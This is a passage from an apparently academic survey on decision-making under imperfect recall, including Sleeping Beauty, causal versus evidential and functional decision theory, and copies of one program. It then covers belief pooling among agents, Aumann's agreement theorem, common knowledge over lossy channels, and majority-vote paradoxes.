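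Battigalli therefore lets an agent change its action at only one of the information sets that the plan reaches. Every optimal plan passes this test, but so do some inferior ones, including the repair convention worth 8.2. Piccione and Rubinstein accept the test for teams that cannot pass on orders, but note that orders can sometimes get through even when communication is poor. For example, an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery may still be able to tell it to fire. In the repair system, a single bit from node 1 would raise the payoff from 8.8 to 10.

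*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends multiself equilibria to games with several players and proves that every finite game has one. In one example, an absentminded driver is fleeing from a policeman. The policeman waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond both exits, and a camera ensures that the driver is caught if she takes the second exit. She escapes if she takes the first exit while he is on the highway, or passes both exits while he is at the first. If she must randomise separately at each exit, the game has no Nash equilibrium.

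The game does have multiself equilibria, but they can be poor. In one, the policeman waits at the first exit and the driver always exits. Driving on at only one junction would not help her, because she expects to exit at the other, where the camera is. Driving on at both would let her escape every time. Lambert and colleagues accept that their equilibria are less relevant when a player has more control over future actions.

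### Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful driving assistant

The driver knows the layout of the road, so his probability of 0.6 is a self-locating belief about which moment he is in. The best-known puzzle about such beliefs is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which philosophers usually cite from a 2000 paper by Adam Elga.

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All awakenings feel the same to her, and she knows the whole procedure. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

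Conitzer's driving assistant, which keeps no record of its interventions, faces the same puzzle. Half the cars have careful drivers, who get into one dangerous situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. When the assistant takes over, how likely is it that the driver is careful?

The argument for 1/2 is that the assistant learns nothing new when it takes over. It already knew that every driver would need it at least once. Its probability for a careful driver was 1/2 before the first trip, so it should still be 1/2. Beauty likewise knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin landed.

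One can argue for 1/3 by counting interventions. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, the 500 careful drivers account for 500 interventions and the 500 careless drivers for 1,000, so a third of all interventions involve a careful driver. Similarly, if the researchers repeated Beauty's experiment every week, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

Both sides agree that half of the cars have careful drivers and that a third of the interventions involve a careful driver. They disagree about which fraction should guide the assistant when it takes over.

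### Two belief rules and two decision theories

The numbers 1/2 and 1/3 are specific to this story, but the reasoning behind each applies to any decision tree. Tewolde and colleagues define the two general rules as follows.

Generalised thirding gives each decision point h in an information set I a probability in proportion to how often the strategy reaches it:

P(h | I) = P(h) / Σ P(h′), summed over all points h′ in I

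The denominator is the expected number of visits to the information set, which can be greater than 1. Each of Beauty's three possible awakenings happens with probability 1/2, so the expected number of awakenings is 3/2 and each gets a probability of 1/3.

Generalised double halving assigns probabilities to complete paths through the tree. For every path z that crosses the information set at least once,

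P(z | I) = P(z) / P(I)

where P(I) is the probability that the agent reaches the information set at all. Beauty's heads path and tails path both contain an awakening, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. If she then learns that it is Monday, heads still gets 1/2, because both paths include a Monday awakening. The word "double" refers to this second 1/2. A halfer who split the probability of tails evenly between the two days and then applied Bayes' rule would move to 2/3 for heads on learning that it was Monday.

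Piccione and Rubinstein defined both rules in 1997 and said they had no firm view about which was right. The rules give the same result in a tree without absentmindedness.

An agent also needs a rule for choosing. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes, so the agent treats its behaviour at every other decision point as fixed. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it has taken that action. If the agent chooses an action now, it should expect to make the same choice whenever it is in the same information set.

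The driver was using causal decision theory with generalised thirding when he assigned probability 0.6 to being at the first junction and found that both actions were worth 1.6. Suppose he instead uses evidential decision theory with generalised double halving. Every trip passes at least one junction, so P(I) = 1 and each complete trip has the same probability as when he was in the bar. If he continues with probability p at this junction, he expects to do the same at every junction. His expected payoff is again 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3.

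A driver who mixes the pairs departs from the best plan. For each combination, the table shows the probability of continuing that the driver would not want to change, and the payoff per trip at that probability. A causal halfer needs a probability of being at each junction, so his row is calculated by splitting each trip's probability equally among the junctions it passes. An evidential thirder recalculates these probabilities for each choice he considers.

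| Decision theory | Belief rule | Probability of continuing | Expected payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Evidential | Double halving | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Causal | Halving, split equally | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Evidential | Thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |

The evidential thirder counts repeated visits twice, once in his beliefs and again when he assumes he makes the same choice on every visit, while the causal halfer does not count them.

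For both matching pairs, Tewolde and colleagues define an equilibrium as a strategy that the agent has no reason to change at any information set it reaches. They credit Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer with showing in 2022 that every ex ante optimal strategy is an equilibrium for the evidential pair, and that every equilibrium for the evidential pair is also one for the causal pair. The reverse does not hold in either case.

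They show this with a game in which the agent first picks L, C or R. Choosing C ends the game. Choosing L makes the agent face the same choice again without knowing that it has already made it, and a second L or a C then ends the game. Choosing R at either point leads to a final choice between X and Y, which the agent makes without knowing whether it chose L earlier. X pays 5 if the agent chose L and then R, Y pays 1 if it chose R the first time, and every other outcome pays 0.

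- The best strategy is to choose L or R with equal probability and then X. It earns 5/4.
- Choosing R and then Y earns 1. It is an equilibrium for both pairs, because changing the rule at only one information set never helps.
- Choosing C, with X planned for the final choice, earns 0. A causal agent has no reason to change, since a single departure can never produce both an L and an R. An evidential agent would switch to randomising between L and R.

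The evidential equilibria are the person-by-person optimal rules of a team with one member for each information set. The causal equilibria are the strategies at which no small shift in the probabilities raises the payoff to first order, so they can include strategies that larger shifts would improve. Finding either kind can be computationally hard.

### What the betting arguments refute

Philosophers have tried to decide between 1/2 and 1/3 by asking which belief would lead an agent to lose money. They usually use a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Piccione and Rubinstein gave a weaker version in 1997. A coin decides whether the agent reaches an information set once or twice. On each visit, someone offers a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one visit and loses $1 otherwise. A halfer accepts every time and loses 45 cents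 on average.

Christopher Hitchcock argued in 2004 that a bookmaker can make a halfer's loss certain. Suppose the bookmaker offers Beauty a bet on Sunday that wins $15 if the coin lands tails and loses $15 if it lands heads. At each awakening he offers her another bet, which wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A halfer regards all these bets as fair, so a small bonus would persuade her to take them. After heads she loses $15 and wins $10. After tails she wins $15 but loses $10 twice. She ends up $5 down either way. A thirder refuses the awakening bets, because she expects to lose $3.33 on each.

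The argument works only if the halfer evaluates each bet separately. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out in 2008 that it fails against a halfer who follows evidential decision theory. If she accepts the bet now, she expects to accept it at every awakening. She therefore calculates half of $10 minus half of $20, an expected loss of $5, and declines. Hitchcock's bets count against combining halving with causal decision theory, but not against halving itself.

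In 2010, Rachael Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books within a certain class of settings. She also gave a Dutch book against evidential thirders. These results don't decide between 1/2 and 1/3, because each is immune when paired with the right decision theory.

Conitzer then found a Dutch book against evidential decision theory in a slightly wider class of settings. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) gives a simpler example of the same weakness. ("De se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself, including where and when one is.) A three-sided coin lands heads, tails or edge with equal probability. Heads leads to one awakening in a red room, tails to one in a blue room, and edge to one in each. At each awakening Beauty presses Left or Right. Left pays 3 after heads or tails and nothing after edge. Right pays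 2 after edge and nothing otherwise.

Always pressing Left earns 2 on average, and always pressing Right earns 4/3. When Beauty wakes in the red room, generalised thirding and generalised double halving both give heads and edge a probability of 1/2 each. (Some other versions of halving give different numbers, but Conitzer shows that adding an awakening without a choice after heads and after tails removes the difference.) The rooms play identical roles, so an evidential agent takes pressing Right in the red room as strong evidence that she also presses Right in the blue room. She values Right at 2 (half of 4) and Left at 1.5 (half of 3), so she presses Right and earns less on average than if she always pressed Left.

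The evidential pairing of Tewolde and colleagues avoids this error by definition, because the agent's choice changes its expectations only within the current information set. Beauty would then value Right at 1 and keep pressing Left. This restriction is hard to justify for copies of one program, which are likely to respond in the same way to slightly different inputs.

Conitzer also proves a result that favours thirding. He calls a game additive if each action adds its own amount to the total payoff and affects neither later awakenings nor what Beauty knows when they occur. In such a game, a causal thirder always maximises her expected total payoff. That expected total weights each awakening's contribution by the probability of the coin result that causes it, and a thirder's beliefs within an information set use the same weights.

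A halfer who follows causal decision theory can choose the option that earns less on average. Suppose Left pays 3 at a heads awakening and Right pays 2 at each tails awakening. On waking, the halfer expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left. But over the whole experiment, Right earns 2 on average and Left only 1.5. Conitzer does not think this settles the puzzle. A committed halfer may reply that once Beauty is awake, she should maximise her expected payoff given her beliefs at that moment, even if this no longer maximises the total.

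Outside additive games, payoffs are a poor guide to beliefs. In 2013, James Shaw published a game in which a causal thirder earns $200 but could have earned an average of $250, and he took this as evidence for halving. Conitzer replies with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times.

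Suppose Beauty is sure that she makes the same choice on the other two days. Pressing Right instead of Left today then raises her payoff by $100, from $200 to $300 if she presses Left on the other days and from $0 to $100 if she presses Right. A causal agent therefore presses Right every day and gets $100, although pressing Left every day would have paid $200. Her beliefs cannot be at fault, since everyone agrees that each day has a probability of 1/3.

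Oesterheld and Conitzer's result helps show that this is a failure of coordination. If Beauty can randomise, her best plan is to press Right with a probability of about 0.15, which earns about $221. That plan is an equilibrium for a causal thirder, but so is pressing Right every day. The theorem guarantees that the best plan is among the equilibria, but it does not determine which equilibrium an agent will adopt.

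### Copies that choose alike

Sleeping Beauty's awakenings share one total payoff, but in Conitzer's example, two self-driving cars of the same make serve different owners. Suppose each owner gets 3 if both cars drive defensively and 1 if both drive aggressively. If only one car drives aggressively, its owner gets 4 and the other owner gets 0.

The causal argument for driving aggressively is that neither car can affect what the other does when they meet. If the other car is defensive, driving aggressively raises the payoff from 3 to 4, and if it is aggressive, from 0 to 1. The match between the two choices does not change this.

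The opposing argument is that both cars run the same program, so the other car will make the same choice. The only possible results are then 3 for both or 1 for both, and driving defensively is better. An evidential decision theorist reaches this conclusion from the correlation alone, which need not be perfect. With these payoffs, driving defensively has the higher expected value whenever the cars' choices are more than 2/3 likely to match.

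Functional decision theory, which Conitzer attributes to Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, gives a different reason. Both cars compute the same function, so its output cannot be "aggressive" in one car and "defensive" in the other. The agent should therefore choose as if it were setting the output everywhere the function runs. Under this theory, agents also act as they would have committed to act in advance.

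The dispute makes little practical difference to a manufacturer that writes the software for both cars. Its decision causes both cars' behavior, so even a causal decision theorist would program them to drive defensively. The dispute matters again if the cars can reconsider on the road, or if another firm can build a car that detects and exploits defensive drivers.

Self-locating beliefs can sometimes lead an agent that follows causal decision theory to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a visible $1,000 untouched. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the closed box is already full or empty. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the idea that the predictor may work by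 simulating the agent. The agent should then give some probability to being the simulation, in which case leaving the $1,000 would cause the predictor to fill the box.

If that probability is 1/2 and the simulated agent cares about the real one's money, leaving the $1,000 has an expected benefit of $500,000 and an expected cost of $500. Cooper and colleagues study how far this approach generalises. Uncertainty about identity alone does not help the two cars, because driving aggressively adds 1 to the payoff of a car's own owner whichever car it is.

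Conitzer objects to functional decision theory with an extortion example that came out of an e-mail exchange with Levinstein and Soares. An entity that predicts perfectly will give the agent $100 if it believes the agent would otherwise do something disastrous for everyone, equivalent to a loss of $1,000. The agent learns about this only after the entity has decided not to pay. On Conitzer's account, functional decision theory recommends the disastrous action even then, because an agent with that disposition would have been paid, and he considers this unacceptable.

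One possible defence is that a perfect predictor would have paid such an agent, so the agent would never be in the position Conitzer describes, but this depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor wrongly withholds payment with probability e, the policy is worth 100(1 − e) − 1,000e dollars, which is positive only if e is below 1/11. Even with a small error rate, some agents following the policy will cause the disaster and gain nothing. The defence also assumes that the policy's average value is the right standard for an agent that already knows it has not been paid, which Conitzer disputes.

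### Comparing policies without beliefs

In many of the cases above, a designer can simply install the policy with the highest expected payoff, without settling any self-locating belief. The driver maximises 4p − 3p² in the bar, and Beauty can work out on Sunday which bets lose money. Conitzer suggests that in practice it may not matter which theory of self-locating belief a system uses, as long as the designer combines it with the right decision theory.

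The driving assistant shows what happens to the disputed probabilities. Suppose it must report a probability x that the driver is careful, and its operator penalises the squared error. If the operator scores every intervention, the expected penalty per car is

½ × (1 − x)² + ½ × 2x²

which is lowest at x = 1/3. If the operator scores each car only once, the factor of 2 disappears and the best report is 1/2. The designer gets both answers without deciding what the assistant ought to believe. The number of interventions still enters the calculation, but as part of the payoff, where the operator's scoring rule settles how to count it.

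Comparing policies by expected payoff has a flaw too, because it gives no weight to situations that a policy never reaches. If the repair system's policy is always to restore the backup, its score is the same whichever repair it prescribes for step 2. If a software error sends a fault to step 2 anyway, the comparison gives no reason to expect a sensible repair. Halpern and Pass therefore define an equilibrium in which players commit before the game to strategies that remain optimal even at points the game should not reach.

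The comparison also requires a moment when someone chooses for all the nodes, and the extortion case shows that people can refuse to follow a policy even when its average is high. For complicated environments, Conitzer would keep using beliefs and extend existing tools, such as Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another), to handle self-locating beliefs.

An expected total is a suitable standard only for nodes that care about the total. Conitzer imagines a Beauty who is rational but cares only about the immediate future. Researchers wake her on both Monday and Tuesday but give her chocolate only on Tuesday. She hopes that today is Tuesday, although the total amount of chocolate is the same whichever day it is. Comparing policies on Sunday cannot capture that hope, which depends on how likely she thinks it is that today is Tuesday.

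## Proofs about pooling beliefs and reaching agreement

Nodes that have seen different evidence can each follow Bayes' rule and still assign different probabilities to the same event. Without shared memory, they can combine their evidence only by exchanging messages, and the simplest message is the probability itself. Proofs from statistics, economics and computer science show when such messages are enough and how long the nodes must exchange them before they agree.

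### Three ways to combine two reports

Suppose two nodes monitor a machine that is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Each node reads a private sensor, and both read a third, public sensor. Every sensor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three sensors indicate a fault.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Each reading multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Each node has two readings, so its odds are (7/3)² = 49/9 and it reports a probability of 0.845. An operator who sees only these reports might combine them in one of three ways.

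- **Averaging** gives 0.845. An average can never exceed the highest report, so it ignores the fact that the two private sensors support each other.
- **Multiplying the odds** gives (49/9)², a probability of 0.967. This is too high because the public sensor counts twice.
- **Corrected Bayesian pooling** multiplies the odds and then divides by the odds that the public sensor alone supports. The result is (7/3)³, a probability of 0.927, which is what a single agent with all three readings would conclude.

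Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the general rule for n agents, which they trace to work by Robert Bordley and Franz Dietrich. If Oᵢ is the odds that agent i reports and O₀ is the odds given only the information that all agents share, then

joint odds = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / O₀ⁿ⁻¹

Each agent's odds equal O₀ multiplied by a factor for its private evidence. The product of the n reports therefore contains O₀ⁿ, and dividing by O₀ⁿ⁻¹ leaves one factor of O₀. The rule is exact if the agents' private pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome and the shared information.

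The shared information includes the prior. If two nodes have no evidence about an event with a prior probability of 10%, both report 10%, and multiplying their odds gives a probability of about 1.2%.

The next table compares the rules for other readings in the two-node example. In every column, the public sensor indicates a fault.

| Rule | Both private sensors indicate a fault | Only one does | Neither does |
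|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.845 | 0.672 | 0.500 |
| Multiplying odds | 0.967 | 0.845 | 0.500 |
| Corrected pooling | 0.927 | 0.700 | 0.300 |

In the last column each node has one reading for a fault and one against, so both report 50%. Together they have one reading for and two against, which makes the correct probability 30%.

To combine the nodes' reports correctly, the operator must know which readings the nodes share. Two reports of 0.845 justify a combined probability of 0.845 if both nodes read the same two sensors, 0.927 if they have one reading in common, and 0.967 if they read four different sensors. Averaging is right in the first case and multiplying in the last, but the operator cannot tell from the reports which case applies.

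### What a probability leaves out

Sometimes no rule for combining the agents' reported probabilities can recover the answer. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. The order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type. Whatever type an agent sees, it correctly gives a 50% probability that the delivery matches the order. All three pooling rules then return 50%. Yet if either agent names its connector type, the other knows whether the delivery matches the order.

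Corrected pooling fails here because the two facts are not independent once the outcome is fixed. If the delivery matches, the type one agent sees determines the type the other sees.

Chu and Shen measure this kind of failure by the reporting loss, the information about the answer that disappears when agents send probabilities in place of evidence:

Δ = I(Y; U | S, P*)

- Y is the outcome, equal to 1 or 0. In the example, Y = 1 if the connectors match.
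- S is the information that all the agents share.
- U is the list of everything the agents know privately, with Uᵢ for agent i.
- P* is the list of their exact probabilities, where Pᵢ* = P(Y = 1 | S, Uᵢ).
- I is conditional mutual information. Here it is the average amount by which learning U would reduce the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows S and P*.

They measure uncertainty by logarithmic loss, under which a forecaster who gave probability p to the actual outcome receives a penalty of −log p. The lowest expected penalty for a forecaster who knows S and some further information Z is the conditional entropy H(Y | S, Z). The reporting loss is the difference between two such penalties, H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U). In the connector example, a forecaster with only the reports has an expected penalty of log 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A forecaster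 with both facts has a penalty of zero, so the reporting loss is about 0.693 nats.

The reporting loss in the sensor example is zero, but a poor pooling rule can still waste information. The expected penalty over all possible readings is 0.482 for corrected pooling, 0.511 for averaging, 0.534 for multiplying the odds and 0.541 for a single node working alone.

In an intermediate case, two agents each have a 70%-reliable sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit code. Together, the digits reveal the machine's state exactly, but a single digit reveals nothing about it. The agents' probabilities convey their readings but not the code, and the reporting loss is 0.541. If the complete code is only 70% reliable, the loss falls to 0.060.

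These figures are for agents that compute their probabilities perfectly, so more capable agents cannot remove the loss. Real agents also make errors, but in Chu and Shen's tests the measured penalty for one language model stayed within 0.020 nats of the theoretical value.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

After hearing each other's reports, two nodes can revise their probabilities and report again. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved a theorem that limits where these revisions can end. It relies on the idea of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If two agents start from a common prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal, even if neither agent knows what evidence the other has.

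In the proof, let C be the set of states of the world that remain possible given everything that is common knowledge. Node 1's information sets divide C into parts. Node 1 must assign the event the same probability p in every part, since otherwise p would not be common knowledge. The event's probability within C is an average of its probabilities in the parts, so it is also p. The same argument for node 2 gives q. Both nodes use the same prior, so the event has only one probability within C, and p = q.

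Each node must also know what the other would know in every possible state of the world, because otherwise it could not tell what the other's announcement implies. Aaronson explains in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that the theory meets this requirement by including the agents' mental states in the description of the world.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of a common prior. Copies of one program come closer to sharing a prior than people do, because they start out identical, but models from different companies may not. The theorem also covers only beliefs, so agents with different utilities can agree on every probability and still prefer different actions.

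### How long agreement takes

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described in 1982 how agents can reach the state that Aumann's theorem assumes. The agents take turns announcing their current estimates, and each updates on what it hears. In an example based on a formula that Aaronson uses, a database fault cuts off two thirds of a company's customers, and a network fault cuts off the other third. The faults are independent, and each has probability 1/2. Node 1 knows that the database has failed, and node 2 knows that the network is working.

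1. Node 1 expects a loss of 2/3 plus half of 1/3, so it announces 5/6.
2. Node 2 infers that the database has failed, because node 1 would otherwise have announced 1/6. It announces 2/3.
3. Node 1 infers that the network is working, because node 2 would otherwise have announced 1. It also moves to 2/3.

Every informative announcement rules out some possible states, so if there are finitely many states, the announcements eventually stop being informative. The agents' estimates are then common knowledge and therefore equal.

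Aaronson showed that this does not require an absurdly long conversation. He considers agents who estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, and asks when their estimates will lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The answer is after at most

1/(δε²)

messages, however much the agents know. To agree within 0.1 in 90% of cases, they need at most 1,000 messages.

The proof tracks the average square of an agent's estimate. An agent with no information always gives the same estimate. As it learns more, its estimates spread out towards 0 and 1, which raises their average square. Until the agents reach the required level of agreement, each message increases this average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

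An agent can also send just "high", "low" or "medium" to show how its estimate compares with that of an imaginary observer who has seen only the earlier messages. The number of messages depends on δ and ε in the same way, though Aaronson's proof gives a much larger constant. For N agents in a network where a message can get from any agent to any other in at most d steps, the number of messages grows as Nd²/(δε²).

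The probabilities in Aaronson's theorem come from the agents' own prior, so if that prior is badly wrong, the theorem does not predict how often they will actually agree. The theorem also assumes that the agents can carry out the Bayesian calculations, and Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes too many steps to be practical.

Conversations between Bayesian agents would look quite different from human ones. In another of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. She may think he knows something that will make his estimate lower or higher than hers, but her own estimate already accounts for both possibilities.

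### Calibration in place of full rationality

No trained model has an exact prior over all states of the world, so *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayesian rationality with a condition on the agents' track records.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Collina and colleagues apply this idea to conversations. Each day, a model and a doctor see different information about a patient. They take turns giving predictions until they agree, and then learn the outcome. The model is conversation-calibrated if its predictions are right on average for every combination of the doctor's last prediction and its own reply. For example, on days when the doctor says 30% and the model replies 60%, the patient must have the illness 60% of the time. This must hold in every round, and the doctor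 must meet the same condition.

A Bayesian's probability has to be right given the whole conversation and all of the Bayesian's private evidence. Conversation calibration involves only the last two predictions, so there are few enough combinations to check against past records. Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that adjusts any predictive model until it approximately meets this condition. They also prove that a Bayesian with a correct prior always meets it, so their assumption is strictly weaker than assuming such a Bayesian.

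If both parties are conversation-calibrated, over a long enough series of days they agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either party's initial ones, and longer conversations improve accuracy more.

The parties can exchange recommended actions instead of numbers. They stop when each considers the other's recommendation within ε of the best available. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 when ε and δ are both 0.1, compared with 1,000 for numerical predictions. With more than two parties, it is enough for one central party to be conversation-calibrated with each of the others, and each of them with it.

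The guarantee applies to repeated tasks whose outcomes become known. The calibration algorithm also needs the history of earlier days. Nodes that start every session without memory could use the algorithm only if the operator stored that history and loaded it each time.

### When agreement pools the evidence

The two agents in the connector example agree before they exchange any messages. Both say 50%, each can predict that the other will, and announcing more probabilities can't teach them anything. They satisfy every assumption of Aumann's theorem, and they are perfectly calibrated because half of all deliveries match. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use an example of the same form in *Collaborative Prediction* and note that researchers have known since Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's paper that agreement does not imply pooling. Aaronson points out more simply that two agents who ignore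 all their evidence and always say 1/2 agree immediately.

Agreement does pool the evidence under further conditions. *Collaborative Prediction* uses a "weak learning" condition that compares three classes of predictive models. One class uses only the first party's information, another only the second party's, and the third uses both. The condition requires that whenever some model in the joint class predicts better than a constant guess, some model in one of the separate classes does too, even if only slightly. When this condition holds, a suitably calibrated conversation ends with predictions at least as accurate as those of the best model in the joint class.

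The condition keeps the parties from settling on a shared prediction that they could still improve. Whenever improvement is possible, at least one party can find part of it in its own information, and its next announcement passes that part on. The connector example fails the condition because comparing the two types predicts the outcome perfectly, but knowing only one type is no better than guessing.

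Collina and colleagues also prove that two Bayesians who agree are at least as accurate as the best linear function of their combined information, whatever their common prior. In the connector example, the best linear function is the constant 1/2, so the theorem guarantees only that they do at least as well as always predicting 1/2.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) assumes, roughly, that one agent's evidence helps someone who already has the other's evidence no more than it helps someone who does not, and that this remains true throughout the conversation. Economists call such pieces of evidence substitutes. Under this condition, Aaronson's protocol brings both agents within ε of the accuracy they would have with all the evidence, using a number of bits proportional to 1/ε³. The connector types are the opposite of substitutes, since each is useless alone but together they determine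 the answer.

Without such conditions, agreement can be slow and yield little. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents that announce only which action they think is best. These agents can need arbitrarily many bits to reach agreement, even on problems that require little communication. The payoff from agreement also falls exponentially as problems require more communication. The practical alternative is for nodes to send the facts themselves whenever the answer may depend on combining them.

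### Why a lossy channel prevents common knowledge

Aumann's theorem assumes that the agents' probabilities are common knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show how hard common knowledge is to attain for machines that communicate by messages. They arrange a group's knowledge in levels. At the lowest level, a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know it. The two connector agents have this kind of knowledge about whether the delivery matches. Higher levels require that someone in the group knows the fact, then that everyone does, then that everyone knows that everyone does, and so on up to common knowledge. The levels coincide if the processors all base their knowledge on one shared memory, but with separate memories the levels differ, and the processors must send messages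 to reach a higher one.

Jim Gray's 1978 coordinated attack problem shows why exchanging messages may never produce common knowledge. Two generals camp on opposite hills with an enemy between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone is defeated. They have no prior plan and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

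General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. Even if the message arrives, A does not know that it did, so B sends a confirmation. B then does not know whether the confirmation arrived, so A must confirm it. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but the generals always need one more level.

Halpern and Moses give a short proof that no protocol can succeed. Suppose one does, and the generals attack after a certain number of deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also have attacked if the enemy had captured the messenger. The protocol guarantees that the generals attack together, so the other general would then have attacked without receiving the message. The last message was therefore unnecessary. By the same argument, so was each message before it, and the generals would attack without any communication. This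 contradicts the assumption that they had no plan.

The general theorem is that if messages may fail to arrive, no fact can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. This holds even in a run where every message arrives. It also holds if delivery is certain but can take arbitrarily long.

A small uncertainty about timing can prevent common knowledge. Suppose a message always arrives, either immediately or after exactly one second, but has no time stamp. The sender must wait one second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver cannot tell when that second began, so the sender must wait another second to be sure that the receiver knows the sender is sure. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, so they never reach common knowledge. If the delay were always exactly one second, they would reach it after one second. A shared clock and a time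 stamp on the message would also let them reach it.

### Weaker knowledge that is enough for action

Halpern and Moses argue that all practical systems have some uncertainty about timing, so strictly speaking their nodes cannot gain common knowledge. Such systems still coordinate routinely, because common knowledge is necessary only for actions that must be exactly simultaneous, and few tasks require that.

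If nodes only have to act within a short time ε of one another, "ε-common knowledge" is enough. This means that everyone comes to know the fact within a period of length ε, everyone comes to know within such a period that this is so, and so on. A broadcast creates ε-common knowledge if it is certain to reach all nodes within ε of one another. Similarly, when several sites in a distributed database record the same transaction at slightly different moments, their records conflict briefly and then match again.

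If messages can get lost, no protocol can guarantee even this weaker goal, that the second general will eventually attack once the first has.

The generals can still make failure very unlikely. Suppose each messenger has a 10% chance of capture, independently of the others. General A sends three messengers with the same order and attacks at dawn regardless, and B attacks if at least one of them arrives. A attacks alone only if all three are captured, which happens with probability 0.001. If a joint attack is worth 1, a lone attack −10 and no attack 0, this plan has an expected payoff of about 0.99. A team that maximises expected payoff should therefore attack, although a general who insists on being certain that the other will attack never will.

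Nodes can also hold equal estimates without common knowledge of them. In the example of the lost customers, nodes 1 and 2 both estimate 2/3 once node 2's announcement arrives, even if node 2 never learns that the announcement arrived.

### When majority votes contradict each other

Many systems exchange verdicts instead of probabilities and settle each question by majority vote. Suppose three nodes follow the rule that they should restore a backup if and only if the backup is intact and the live data are damaged. Each node's own answers are consistent.

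| | Is the backup intact? | Are the data damaged? | Restore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Node 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Node 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions for restoring the backup but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This problem, called the "doctrinal paradox" or "discursive dilemma", first drew attention in studies of courts with several judges.

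List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that neither majority voting nor any other procedure for combining judgements on connected propositions like these can meet all of the following conditions.

- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgements.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that the group's verdict on each depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for each.
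- The group's verdicts are consistent and leave no question open.

The table contains the main step of a proof. "The backup is intact", "the data are damaged" and "do not restore" have two supporters each. A procedure that treats all members alike and all propositions alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them violates the rule for restoring. Rejecting them also violates the rule, because it means concluding that the backup is not intact, that the data are not damaged and that the nodes should restore.

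In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit also discuss how groups can avoid the impossibility result, and they find that some established practices already do. Every way of avoiding it requires giving up at least one of its conditions.

A group can stop treating all propositions alike. It might vote only on the two conditions and derive the decision from the results, or vote only on the decision. Here the first method restores the backup and the second does not. Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each node judges each condition correctly with probability 0.7, independently of everything else. When both conditions hold, voting on the conditions leads to the right decision with probability 0.61, compared with 0.49 for voting on the decision. When only one condition holds, voting on the conditions wrongly restores the backup with probability 0.17, compared with 0.11 for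 voting on the decision. The better choice depends on whether wrongly restoring the backup or failing to restore it would do more damage.

Another option is to leave some questions open. If the group accepts a proposition only when more than two thirds of its members do, it can never accept both conditions together with "do not restore". A consistent member accepts at most two of those three propositions, so all three cannot have more than two-thirds support. In the example, the group would reach no verdict on any of the three questions. Treating members unequally also works, for instance by letting one designated node decide everything, but this discards what the other nodes know.

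Some patterns of views among the members rule out the contradiction. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) describes groups whose members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the majority always agrees with the middle member, whose judgements are consistent. The three nodes cannot be lined up this way because each is alone in its answer to one of the questions, so each would have to stand at one of the two ends.

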